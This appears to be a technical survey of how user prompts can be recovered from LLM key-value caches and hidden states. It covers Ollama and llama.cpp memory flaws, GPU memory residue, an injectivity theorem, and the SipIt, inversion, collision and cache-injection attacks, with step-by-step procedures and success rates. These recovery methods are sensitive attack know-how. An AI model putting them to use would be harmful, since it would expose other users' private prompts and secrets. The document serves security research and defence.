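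CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a second entry, CVE-2026-5757, which Jeremy Brown found with the help of AI. The cause is much the same, as Ollama trusted a file to state correctly how many numbers it contained. CERT says an attacker might also be able to write to the heap, which could give them control of the whole system. On April 22, CERT said that it had been unable to reach Ollama and that no patch was available. By then, Ollama had shown Cyera a fix for the first flaw. Version 0.17.1 may therefore fix both, but neither CERT nor OSV confirms this.

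### Leftover text and restored conversations in llama.cpp

Ollama's bug exposed prompts because they were still in memory. To find out how long prompts stay there, Ibrahim and colleagues put a random identifier into each prompt they sent to a llama.cpp server, then searched the server's memory for it. After 12 users had taken turns, the researchers could recover the prompts of 11, with 110 copies in total. A single request left 13 or 14 copies. The server makes new copies as it reads the request and inserts the prompt into a chat template, then frees the memory without erasing it. The attacker is assumed to be another program running under the same user account as the server.

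The researchers then changed llama.cpp to erase the KV cache after use, along with some of the places where it kept text. The number of copies fell to 78, but the researchers could still recover the prompts of 11 of the 12 users. Erasing keys and values therefore gives limited protection against someone who can read the text elsewhere in the same process.

A second experiment came much closer to stealing a KV cache. The llama.cpp server can save a conversation's state and reload it later if the operator enables this feature. According to *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), the "slots" that hold these conversations keep their KV data between requests, so restoring a slot brings back keys and values. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the server checked whether a user had a valid access key, but not whether the saved conversation belonged to that user. In all 200 attempts, one simulated user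 loaded another's conversation.

The model then continued the restored conversation. In 126 of the 200 attempts, it repeated the first user's secret, a random identifier that it had practically no chance of guessing. Gemma and Qwen each repeated the secret in all 50 of their attempts, Nemotron in 25 of 50, and Phi-4 in only one. The first user's state had loaded in every Phi-4 attempt too, so the low rate doesn't mean that the server protected Phi-4's users any better.

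This is similar to Luo and colleagues' injection attack and is strong evidence that a missing permission check can be enough to expose a prompt through its cached state. But the researchers acted as both users on their own servers. They reported the flaw to the developers.

Forensic investigators have a legitimate use for similar methods. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, addresses cases in which a suspect used a language model on a phone and then deleted the chat. Their tool recovers the conversation from memory by extracting tokens, according to *ORISA Accepted to IEEE SP 2026* (Oygenblik, 2026). It also appears to use cached keys and values.

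### When memory is cleared

The operating system prevents programs from reading data that an exited program left in main memory. After stopping the llama.cpp server, Ibrahim and colleagues found none of their identifiers in the memory regions they examined, but they note that the data may have remained in physical memory for some time. Whether a program can read another's leftover data in GPU memory depends on the hardware and driver. Vendors have patched many of the older leaks, but some may remain.

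Cloud providers often assign a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine. In 2016, Zhou and colleagues noted that the GPU stays powered when that virtual machine shuts down, so the GPU's memory keeps its contents. If the provider then gave the GPU to another customer without clearing its memory, the new customer could read the previous customer's data. The researchers reported that their attack also worked on virtualized systems. Current clouds may well clear the memory between customers.

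Providers can also divide one GPU among several virtual machines. Trail of Bits describes NVIDIA's vGPU and AMD's MxGPU as physically partitioning the GPU, which prevents customers from sharing local memory. This separates customers who use the GPU at the same time, but a partition's memory must still be cleared when it passes from one customer to the next.

None of these protections applies inside a serving engine that keeps running. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that vLLM keeps all its cache blocks in one contiguous buffer, each at a fixed address. Freeing a block changes only vLLM's own records, so the GPU driver still treats the memory as in use. Even a driver that always clears released memory would not clear the block until the engine released the whole buffer, which may not happen for weeks.

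The engines don't routinely clear the blocks either. In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine. They explain that when an engine gives a block to a new request, the positions the request hasn't yet filled can still contain an earlier request's values. This is harmless as long as the engine never reads a position before writing to it.

Cheong and colleagues collected 29 past bugs in how the two engines handled cache blocks and found eight new ones. At least eight of the past bugs caused the engine to read positions that the current request had never filled. In one vLLM bug, the engine should have reloaded two blocks from host memory but reloaded only one, then treated both as ready. The model then used whatever was in the other block. Because every block belongs to the same large buffer, the GPU reported no error and the engine did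 not crash.

Bugs like these can mix one user's keys and values into the computation of another user's answer. The usual symptom is a worse answer, and Cheong and colleagues do not report recovering anyone's text this way. A model might conceivably repeat something from a stale block, as Gemma and Qwen did with restored conversations. But those models had the whole conversation, not just a piece of it.

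Erasing blocks when a request ends would remove most of this risk, and it may add little delay. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, erasing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6%. They tested four fairly small models on a workstation, so the effect on a busy data-center engine could be different.

### The record of real incidents

There appears to be no public case in which an attacker stole keys and values from a real service and recovered a prompt from them. The llama.cpp experiment comes closest, but it involved only the researchers' own data. Trail of Bits also attacked its own test system. Cyera and CERT warn about what an attacker could do with the Ollama flaws but name no victims, and The Hacker News calls the attack it describes hypothetical.

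The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Trail of Bits points out that a listener is very hard to detect, because GPUs don't log reads of uninitialized memory. Copying a cache file also leaves the original in place, so the owner might never find out.

A better reason to think such thefts are rare is that attackers usually have an easier option. These cases show that people do gain access to memory they shouldn't, through GPU hardware, ordinary programming errors and missing permission checks. But an attacker who can read a server's main memory will often find the prompt there as plain text. Stealing keys and values becomes worthwhile when the attacker can reach the cache but not the text, as in a shared cache store.

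## Why cached vectors determine the text: the mathematical results

Someone who has a copy of the cache but not the text can recover the text only if different texts produce different cached vectors. They also need a way to find the right text without trying every possible one. Both conditions are easy to show for the first layer. Deeper layers mix in information from earlier tokens. The best argument that texts remain distinguishable there is a 2025 theorem about hidden states, which applies to keys and values only under an extra condition.

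### Looking up a first-layer vector

A first-layer value vector depends only on the token and the model's weights: v(t) = W_V N(E[t]) + β. An attacker can therefore precompute a table of the vectors for every token in the vocabulary and look up a cached vector to find its token. This can work even when W_V has no inverse, because the vocabulary is finite.

A toy model with three tokens and two-dimensional embeddings shows how this works. Here W_V turns two numbers into one, and β is zero.

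| Token | Normalized embedding | Value if W_V = (1, 2) | Value if W_V = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| dog | (3, 4) | 11 | 7 |
| sun | (0, 5) | 10 | 5 |

Suppose W_V is (1, 2) and the stolen value is 11. The equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 11 has infinitely many solutions, including (11, 0) and (1, 5), but only (3, 4) belongs to a token, so the token must be "dog".

With W_V = (1, 1), the lookup fails for "cat" and "sun" because both have the value 5. Their embeddings differ by (5, −5), which is in the null space of W_V, the set of vectors that W_V maps to zero. Lookup works if no two tokens' normalized embeddings differ by a vector in this null space. An attacker can check this for a real model by computing the whole table and looking for duplicates.

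The compressed vectors of latent attention also identify tokens. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes a decoder that uses a linear map to turn a cached vector into an approximate embedding, then picks the token with the nearest real embedding. On the first layer of Kimi-VL, it identified every test token correctly, including tokens not used to fit the map. In the next two layers, its accuracy was 97.5% and 93.4%. Across all the models tested, accuracy was typically between 50% and 80%, and 20% in the worst layer. The decoder processed each vector separately, without the preceding text, so an attacker who used that text could probably do better.

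### Recovering one token at a time

In deeper layers, the vector at position 5 depends on all of the first five tokens. An attacker who guessed the whole prompt at once would face |V|^n possibilities, where |V| is the vocabulary size and n is the number of tokens. For a 20-token prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 10^102.

Causal order makes the search far smaller. Later tokens don't affect earlier vectors, so the attacker can recover the tokens one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at position 1, then at position 2, and so on. This takes at most n|V| trials, or about 2.6 million for the same 20 tokens. In the toy vocabulary, a five-token prompt would need at most 15 trials instead of 243.

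This works because the cache has an entry for every position, so the attacker can check each guess before making the next. Luo and colleagues contrast this with timing attacks on a cache that the engine divides into blocks of 16 tokens. A reply is faster only if the whole block matches, so a timing attacker who knows nothing about the text may have to search |V|^16 combinations.

In each trial, the attacker runs a candidate token through the model up to the layer that the stolen vectors came from. They can keep their own cache for the tokens already recovered, so the model processes only one new token per trial. Even so, a 10,000-token prompt could take 1.3 billion trials, and the order in which the attacker tries the candidates greatly affects the running time. Accepting a wrong token would also spoil the comparisons at later positions.

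The search depends on each candidate producing a different vector after the same prefix. In the first layer, a single table is enough to check this. In deeper layers, each prefix has its own table, and there are far too many prefixes to check them all.

### Why different prompts almost surely give different states

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the function from prompts to last-token hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different hidden states. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

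Cached vectors can determine the text even though several parts of a transformer can give the same output for different inputs, which had led many people to assume otherwise. Normalization, for instance, can discard differences in scale. But those parts accept any vector of real numbers, while there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so a part can give some vectors the same output without doing so for any two prompts. In the toy model, W_V = (1, 2) gives infinitely many pairs of vectors the same output but still gives all three tokens different outputs.

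The theorem applies to a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for a language model, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Its designers draw the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and train it for any fixed number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one over the random initial weights, any two different prompts s and s′ satisfy

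r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where θ stands for the trained weights and r for the last token's final hidden state. Because a token's state doesn't depend on anything after it, the state at any position is also the last-token state of the prompt up to that point.

The toy model shows the idea behind the proof. Let W_V be (w₁, w₂). The value of "cat" is then 5w₁ and that of "sun" is 5w₂, so their squared difference is 25(w₁ − w₂)², which is zero only on the line w₁ = w₂. Similarly, "cat" and "dog" have the same value only on the line w₁ = 2w₂, and "dog" and "sun" only on w₂ = 3w₁. These three lines have no area in the plane of possible weights, so weights drawn at random have zero probability of falling on any of them.

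For a transformer, the squared gap between two prompts' states is a much more complicated function of billions of weights, but the same reasoning works if the function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products, compositions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a transformer with suitable activation functions is built entirely from such functions.

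A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. This need not be true of other functions. For example, ReLU, an older activation function, is zero for every negative input but increases for positive inputs.

To rule out a gap that is zero everywhere, the researchers only need to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, they choose weights that pass this token's embedding straight through to the final state. If the first difference comes earlier, they make one attention head copy information from that position to the last. Each pair of prompts therefore produces the same final state only for a set of weights with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero.

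The probability that the weights are in the collision set stays zero after every step of gradient descent. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. This step is locally reversible except on a set of measure zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten a region with volume into one with no volume. The result also holds for training on small batches, whichever examples they contain.

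One can still deliberately build a model with collisions. The simplest way is to give two tokens identical embeddings, so that swapping one for the other never changes the state.

### How well the theorem fits real models

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found all of them to be real-analytic. This supports their assumption but doesn't prove that the models as a whole are real-analytic. DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, for example, send each token to a few "expert" sub-networks, and a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change the selection.

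Real training also differs from the training the theorem assumes. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer and to smooth versions of other optimizers, including the widely used Adam. But von Strauss warns that the guarantee may fail when training clips gradients or uses low-precision numbers, both of which are common. On a computer, the weights can take only finitely many values, so the theorem's argument about sets with zero volume does not strictly apply. The theorem gives good reason to expect no collisions in a downloaded model, but it can't guarantee there are none.

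For long prompts, finite precision forces some different prompts to share the same last hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, that state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. At about 17 bits per token, there are more possible prompts than possible states once prompts exceed roughly 3,860 tokens, and the model accepts up to 131,072. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so this doesn't show that any two ordinary texts collide. It also doesn't limit the token-by-token search in the same way, because the search uses a separate vector at each position and only has to distinguish one token from another.

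The researchers also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, other text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons in all. With a collision threshold of 0.000001, they found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last.

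Five billion pairs are a tiny share of all possible pairs, and randomly chosen prompts rarely resemble each other. In a more demanding experiment, the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and compared the results. For Gemma 3-1B this produced about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. This test is closer to an attacker's search, which compares candidates that follow the same prefix.

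### SipIt, an algorithm for exact recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the token-by-token search into an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the hidden states at every position of one layer, plus the model's weights up to that layer. At each position it works as follows:

1. Take the tokens recovered so far as the prefix.
2. Choose a token that hasn't been tried yet and run it through the model after that prefix.
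3. Accept the token if its state is within a small distance ε of the stolen state. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

To choose good candidates, SipIt replaces the unknown token's embedding with an adjustable vector. It uses gradient descent to adjust this vector and bring the resulting state closer to the stolen one, then tries the token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. A poor gradient only slows the search, because SipIt would eventually try every token, and the worst case is still n|V| trials.

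SipIt recovered every token in each of these tests, which the researchers ran on a single Nvidia A100 GPU:

| Model | Prompts | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 150 prompts of 100 tokens | 107 to 146 seconds, depending on the type of text |
| Mistral-7B, weights rounded to 4 bits (FP4) | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 112 seconds |
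| Llama-3.1-8B, weights rounded to 4 bits (FP4) | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 549 seconds |

On GPT-2 Small, trying the tokens in random order also recovered everything but took about 65 minutes per prompt. An older method, HardPrompts, recovered nothing. That comparison isn't very informative, because HardPrompts was designed to find approximate prompts for models that combine images and text, and the researchers had to adapt it.

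The 100-token prompts were taken from GPT-2's training data and Wikipedia, or were random sequences of tokens. SipIt recovered the random sequences fastest, so it evidently doesn't need the text to be predictable. This matters for unpredictable text such as passwords and account numbers.

On the two larger models, SipIt tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 270 candidates for Llama-3.1-8B, but still took 55 seconds per token. At that rate, a 10,000-token prompt would take more than six days. This version of SipIt is evidence that exact recovery is possible, but it is impractical for reading large numbers of stolen caches.

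SipIt also can't recover a prompt from its last hidden state alone. The theorem implies that this state almost surely identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. This limitation hardly matters to someone with a complete cache, which has entries for all positions.

### How much error the search tolerates

The attacker's computed vectors may not match the stolen ones exactly, for instance because the two machines use different number formats. Nikolaou and colleagues give a condition under which SipIt still works. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens after the same prefix. Recovery is exact if the error e at every position satisfies

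‖e‖ < Δ/2

An error below half the gap Δ leaves the stolen vector closer to the right candidate than to any other. In the toy model with W_V = (1, 2), the values are 5, 10 and 11, so Δ is 1. If the true value is 10 and the attacker reads 10.4, the nearest token is still "sun". If the attacker reads 10.6, the nearest is "dog", and the attacker would choose that instead.

von Strauss proved that half the smallest gap is exactly the limit at which errors in the worst possible direction can merge two states. Most errors are less harmful. An error of 2 in the value of "cat" would change nothing, because the other tokens are far away. In a vector of 1,024 numbers, typically only about 1/32 of a random error's length lies in the direction of any particular wrong candidate. An attacker who picks the nearest candidate could therefore often succeed with random errors several times larger than Δ/2.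 Someone who adds noise as a defence can't assume that exceeding this limit is enough.

The theorem guarantees that Δ is almost surely above zero, but not that it is large enough to be useful. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final states of two different sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow longer. At some length, the two states round to the same values in the computer's number format. The proof uses sequences that repeat their last token. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found were similar to these sequences. They were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only by a few newlines at the end.

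For ordinary text, the gaps seem to be larger. Using GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues added 1,000 different tokens, one at a time, to each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between the resulting states averaged 1.85 in the first layer and 4.64 in the last. Testing the full vocabulary would create more chances for two states to be close.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives an idea of the size of ordinary errors by comparing TinyLlama-1.1B's hidden states in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. On average, they were 0.0021 apart in the first layer and 0.93 apart in the last. An error of 0.93 is less than half of GPT-2's average smallest gap in its last layer, but more than half of the 0.620 between Llama-3.1-8B's closest prompts. The comparison is rough because the three models have different scales, but it suggests that changing the number format would usually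 not affect the attack, though it might cause errors when two prompts' hidden states are unusually close.

### What quantization changes

Rounding, or quantization, is not real-analytic, because its output stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps. Its effect on an attacker depends on whether the service rounds the weights or the stored vectors.

Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, but an attacker with the same rounded weights can run candidates through the same calculation as the original prompt and still find an exact match. Nikolaou and colleagues present their FP4 results as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise. But if SipIt computed its candidates with the same FP4 weights, the tests contained little or no noise and show only that exact recovery still works on a quantized model.

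Rounding the stored vectors can destroy information, since two different vectors may round to the same numbers. von Strauss calculated how fine the rounding has to be to guarantee that this doesn't happen. If m is the smallest distance between any two states and d is the number of coordinates, a step size δ is safe when

δ < m/√d

For Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, √d is 64. Von Strauss tested rounding on several Llama 3 and Qwen models, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts. No collisions occurred at 8 bits, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deepest layers.

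This shows that coarse rounding can make whole prompts indistinguishable by their last state, though it probably overstates the effect on a real cache. Von Strauss used one step size for each layer, set by the layer's largest value, so a single extreme value made the rounding coarser for all the others. He notes that finer scales can reduce the distortion. The cache also stores keys and values for many layers, so if two candidate tokens look the same in one layer, an attacker can compare them in another.

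### From hidden states to keys and values

Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked KV cache as one way an attacker might get the hidden states that SipIt needs, but an ordinary cache contains keys and values, not hidden states. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) proves that the hidden state at a position exactly determines the key and value there. The reverse isn't always true. In the toy model with W_V = (1, 1), "cat" and "sun" have different embeddings but the same value.

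The search therefore needs a further condition. Let x and x′ be the normalized inputs to a layer for two candidate tokens after the same prefix. Their cached entries differ if

W_k(x − x′) ≠ 0 or W_v(x − x′) ≠ 0

For two inputs to produce different cached vectors at the same position, their normalized forms must differ, and the difference must lie outside the null space of at least one of the key and value projection matrices. RoPE doesn't change this condition, because a rotation preserves the distance between two keys at the same position.

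Grouped-query attention should not make this condition hard to meet, even though it gives W_k a large null space. In Llama-3.1-8B, the null space has at least 3,072 of the 4,096 dimensions, but it has no volume in the full space, just as a line has no area in a plane, and the attacker has to distinguish only finitely many candidates. The published theorem covers only hidden states, but its proof could probably be extended to keys and values. These are also real-analytic functions of the weights, and a layer's inputs x and x′ don't depend on its own W_k and W_v, so it should be easy to find weights that give x and x′ different keys and values.

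The size of the gap is harder to establish by argument. *KVFocus* (2026) shows that, if we ignore normalization, the change in a key is W_k times the change in the hidden state. This gives an upper bound on the change in the key, but no useful lower bound. If most of the difference between two hidden states lies in the null space of W_k, their keys will be almost identical, and a small error could make the attacker confuse them. The Δ in the error condition must therefore come from the cached vectors themselves.

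An attacker with both keys and values has an advantage over one with only keys. *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026) explains that values generally can't be calculated exactly from keys, so values may separate two candidates whose keys are close. Experiments are needed to show whether the gaps are wide enough in practice, and Luo and colleagues measure them on real caches in their collision attack.

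### Whether stored states deserve the protection of the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also argue that any system that stores or transmits hidden states, which they call "the prompt in disguise", should have the same data-protection obligations as one that handles the text. They contrast this with a 2024 discussion paper in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. They point out that the commissioner's paper was about what a model retains from its training data, while hidden states come from what a user has just typed.

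The theorem alone is weak support for this conclusion. An encrypted file also determines its text exactly, but someone without the key can't read it. European data protection law considers the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, so the practical difficulty of recovery matters. Who holds the data also matters, because an attacker without the model's weights can't run SipIt. A prompt without personal data doesn't become personal data when a model processes it.

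The experiments support the claim better than the theorem does, since many people who could read a cache also have the weights. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* similarly concludes from its own measurements that a cache is not an anonymized version of the prompt and needs the same protection as the prompt. If regulators agreed, a service that promised to delete a user's prompts would also have to find and delete the cache blocks made from them, including copies on disks and in shared stores.

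## Laboratory attacks with the full cache and the right model

Nikolaou and colleagues proved and tested their result on hidden states, which left open how easily someone could recover a prompt from keys and values. Luo and colleagues tested this by assuming an attacker who has both a cache and the weights of the model that produced it. They tried three attacks. The inversion attack undoes the projection that produced the keys and values. The collision attack tests candidate tokens until one matches, and the injection attack loads the cache into the model and tells it to repeat the prompt.

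The prompts were 1,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The attacker had matching weights for five of the models, each with between 1 and 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Luo and colleagues also attacked a fine-tuned model using its base model's weights, a harder task that the next section covers. The attacker had only the first, middle or last layer of the cache for inversion and collision, but had every layer for injection.

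In these tests, the attacker starts with an unprotected cache in a known format. The results therefore measure how readable a stolen cache is, but not how often anyone could steal one.

Luo and colleagues scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-L and BERTScore. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order and compares its length with the length of the texts. If the prompt was "Send 900 euros to Anna on Friday" and the attacker gets "Send 500 euros to Anna on Friday", six of the seven words match and the score is 0.86, even though the amount is wrong. BERTScore uses a language model to turn both texts into vectors and compares those, so a good paraphrase also scores well. Identical texts score 1 on both measures. In these tests, reconstructions no better than random text had a ROUGE-L close to 0 and a BERTScore below about 0.1.

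Neither score measures how many prompts an attack recovered exactly. An average of 0.9 could mean that nine prompts in ten were recovered perfectly and the tenth was not recovered at all, or that every recovered prompt had a few mistakes.

### Undoing the projection

The inversion attack runs the formula for keys and values backwards. For a key, the attacker first undoes the RoPE rotation and then multiplies by the inverse of W_k. Values have no rotation, so they need only the inverse of W_v:

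x_i = k_i R_i⁻¹ W_k⁻¹  x_i = v_i W_v⁻¹

The result is x_i, the layer's input at that position. In the first layer, this is the token's normalized embedding, so the attacker only has to find the matching token in the embedding table. LLaMA-7B uses multi-head attention, which makes W_k a square matrix that can have an inverse. The attack scored 1.000 on both measures on LLaMA-7B's first layer.

On LLaMA-7B's middle layer, the BERTScore was 0.065 and the ROUGE-L 0.036, which is no better than chance. The last layer's scores were similar. The algebra should still work at both layers, but x_i now includes information from earlier tokens, so it no longer matches any row of the embedding table.

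Luo and colleagues write that turning such a vector into text would require training a separate model. This probably overstates the difficulty, because SipIt recovers text from deep hidden states without training anything, and *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* presents further attacks designed for deep layers. An attacker could invert LLaMA-7B's keys to get the layer's input, then search for the text that produces it. But the collision attack doesn't need the inversion step, because it searches on the keys and values directly.

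### The grouped-query model that did not resist

Grouped-query attention makes W_k too narrow to invert, so Luo and colleagues used least squares, which normally picks the shortest of the many input vectors that would produce the same key. As expected, the attack failed on the first layers of the 3B and 8B Llama models, but it was almost perfect on Llama-3.2-1B.

Luo and colleagues suggest that this model's projection matrix may have an unusually high rank relative to the width of its hidden state. The rank is the number of independent directions the projection preserves. It can't exceed the width of the keys, so readers can check the suggestion against the models' published dimensions.

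| Model | Hidden state width | Key width | Highest possible ratio | BERTScore, first layer | ROUGE-L, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 25% | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3,072 | 1,024 | 33% | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,024 | 25% | 0.071 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3,584 | 512 | 14% | 0.229 | 0.186 |

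The explanation does not fit these numbers. The 1B model's limit is no higher than the 8B model's and is lower than the 3B model's, yet both larger models resisted the attack. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the lowest limit of all but leaked more than either of them. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5-7B cache of 64K tokens took up 3.5 GiB. Over 28 layers at 16 bits per number, this comes to 512 numbers per key, which agrees with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's key width. The explanation could still hold if the larger Llama models' matrices had a rank far below their width, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

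In the toy model from the previous section, W_V = (1, 2) and the value of "sun" is 10. Least squares returns the shortest solution of x₁ + 2x₂ = 10, which is (2, 4). This is closer to the embedding of "dog" at (3, 4) than to that of "sun" at (0, 5), so the method picks the wrong token. Whether it works depends on how the embeddings lie relative to the directions that the projection keeps, and it may work on Llama-3.2-1B because the embeddings there happen to be arranged favorably.

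Users of the 3B and 8B models, where inversion failed, are still at risk because an attacker can use the first-layer lookup, which needs no inverse. Yi and colleagues used this lookup as a step in their attack on obfuscated caches and identified every token, including in models with grouped-query attention.

### Testing candidate tokens

The collision attack is the token-by-token search from the previous section, with keys and values in place of hidden states, and it works on any layer. At each position, the attacker looks for the candidate token t whose cache entry has the smallest distance D from the stolen one:

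t* = argmin D(K_stolen, K_local(t | recovered text))

D is the Frobenius norm of the difference, which means the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers.

Luo and colleagues avoid trying the whole vocabulary at every position by shortening the search as follows:

1. The attacker has the model predict the next token from the recovered text and sorts the vocabulary from most to least likely.
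2. The attacker runs the 256 most likely candidates as one batch and measures each one's distance from the stolen entry.
3. The attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation of these distances. A candidate more than three standard deviations below the mean counts as a match.
4. If there is a match, the attacker adds it to the recovered text and moves on to the next position. If not, the attacker tries the next 256 candidates.

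Suppose the attacker has recovered "Send 900 euros to" and the next token is "Anna". The model might assign higher probabilities to "the", "your" and "my". If the wrong candidates' distances average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the limit is 35. "Anna" would have a distance close to zero, well below the limit. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the search would stop after the first of 501 possible batches.

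The table gives ROUGE-L for this basic attack and for Collision+, a version with a better threshold.

| Model | Collision, first layer | Collision, middle layer | Collision, last layer | Collision+, lowest of the three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.436 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.709 | 0.617 | 0.680 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.732 | 0.456 | 0.621 | 0.994 |
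| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.825 | 0.443 | 0.564 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.842 | 0.355 | 0.580 | 0.977 |

The basic attack recovers a good part of most prompts but makes many mistakes. Collision+ uses the same stolen data and makes almost none, so the basic attack's mistakes must come from its rule for accepting a candidate.

### Why stopping early causes mistakes

A wrong candidate sometimes falls below the limit by chance. Luo and colleagues found that the wrong tokens' distances roughly follow a normal distribution, in which about 0.13% of values are more than three standard deviations below the mean. If the right token is at rank r in the sorted list, the attack has to reject r − 1 wrong tokens before it reaches the right one, and then has to accept that one:

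P(success) = (1 − p)^(r−1) × P(right token accepted)

Here p is the probability of accepting a wrong token, which is 0.00135 before rounding. At rank 64, even if the attack always accepts the right token when it gets there, the chance of success is 0.99865^63, or 91.84%. That sounds high, but a prompt has many tokens. For 20 tokens at this rank, the chance of making no mistake is 0.9184^20, or about 18%. The formula gives very different results for other ranks:

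| Rank of the right token | Success for one token | No mistake in 20 such tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 99.1% | 83% |
| 64 | 91.8% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 26% | practically 0% |

Many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict and have a low rank. The basic attack is weakest on passwords, account numbers and unusual names, because their tokens are harder to predict and have higher ranks. These may be the parts of a prompt that an attacker wants most.

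The formula models an attacker who tests candidates one at a time. An attacker who tests a whole batch at once could avoid many of these mistakes by choosing the closest match. But if the right token isn't in the first batch, the same calculation gives a 29% chance that at least one of the 256 wrong candidates passes, which stops the search before it reaches the right token.

A stricter limit causes the opposite mistake. If the distances for wrong tokens average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a limit three standard deviations below the mean is −2. A distance can't be negative, so the attack would reject even a perfect match. Luo and colleagues tried several limits on Llama-3.2-1B. The first-layer BERTScore was 0.531 with a limit of two standard deviations, 0.877 with three, and 0.719 with four. The average time rose from 1.17 seconds at two to 21.58 seconds at four, because the search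 continues after missing the right token.

### Calibrating the threshold

For Collision+, the attacker first collects caches for known text and measures how far right and wrong tokens typically are from the cached entries. The right token's distance is rarely zero because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently. The attacker then chooses the distance limit that gives the best chance of success for an assumed rank. Luo and colleagues assumed rank 8 in their main experiments.

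For an excerpt from Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", calibration raised the estimated success rate for a token at rank 64 from 91.84% to 100% on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This estimate comes from a single text, but the results for the 1,000 LMSYS prompts agree with it. BERTScore was 1.000 in every tested layer of all four Llama models and at least 0.983 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

These results are strong evidence that the narrow keys and values of grouped-query models keep candidate tokens far enough apart to be distinguished. This held in the first, middle and last layers of the models tested. The remaining gap in ROUGE-L may not be due to the attack. The three Llama 3 models scored 0.994 in every layer, and the 1B model had the same score under the inversion attack. A few prompts that the tokenizer or the scoring handles badly would produce this pattern.

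Luo and colleagues also tested the attacks on Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training assistants, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Collision+ scored at least 0.999 on both measures in every layer. The basic attack was less consistent, with ROUGE-L scores between 0.493 and 0.923.

The paper describes Collision+ as a chosen-plaintext attack. However, an attacker with the right weights may not need to submit text to the service, because they can produce caches for known text on their own machine. Caches from the service would mainly help if its hardware or number format changed the distances. The Collision+ scores are therefore probably a better guide than the basic ones to the risk from an attacker who has the right model.

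A separate group got similar results with hidden states. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, used the same kind of search on 1,000 passages of web text, each cut to at most 50 tokens. They set their distance limit using 50 other passages, and if no candidate met the limit, they took the closest one. They counted only exact recovery, which is stricter than Luo and colleagues' scoring. Across six layers, the attack recovered every passage from Gemma-2-2B-IT and between 99.7% and 100% of passages from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

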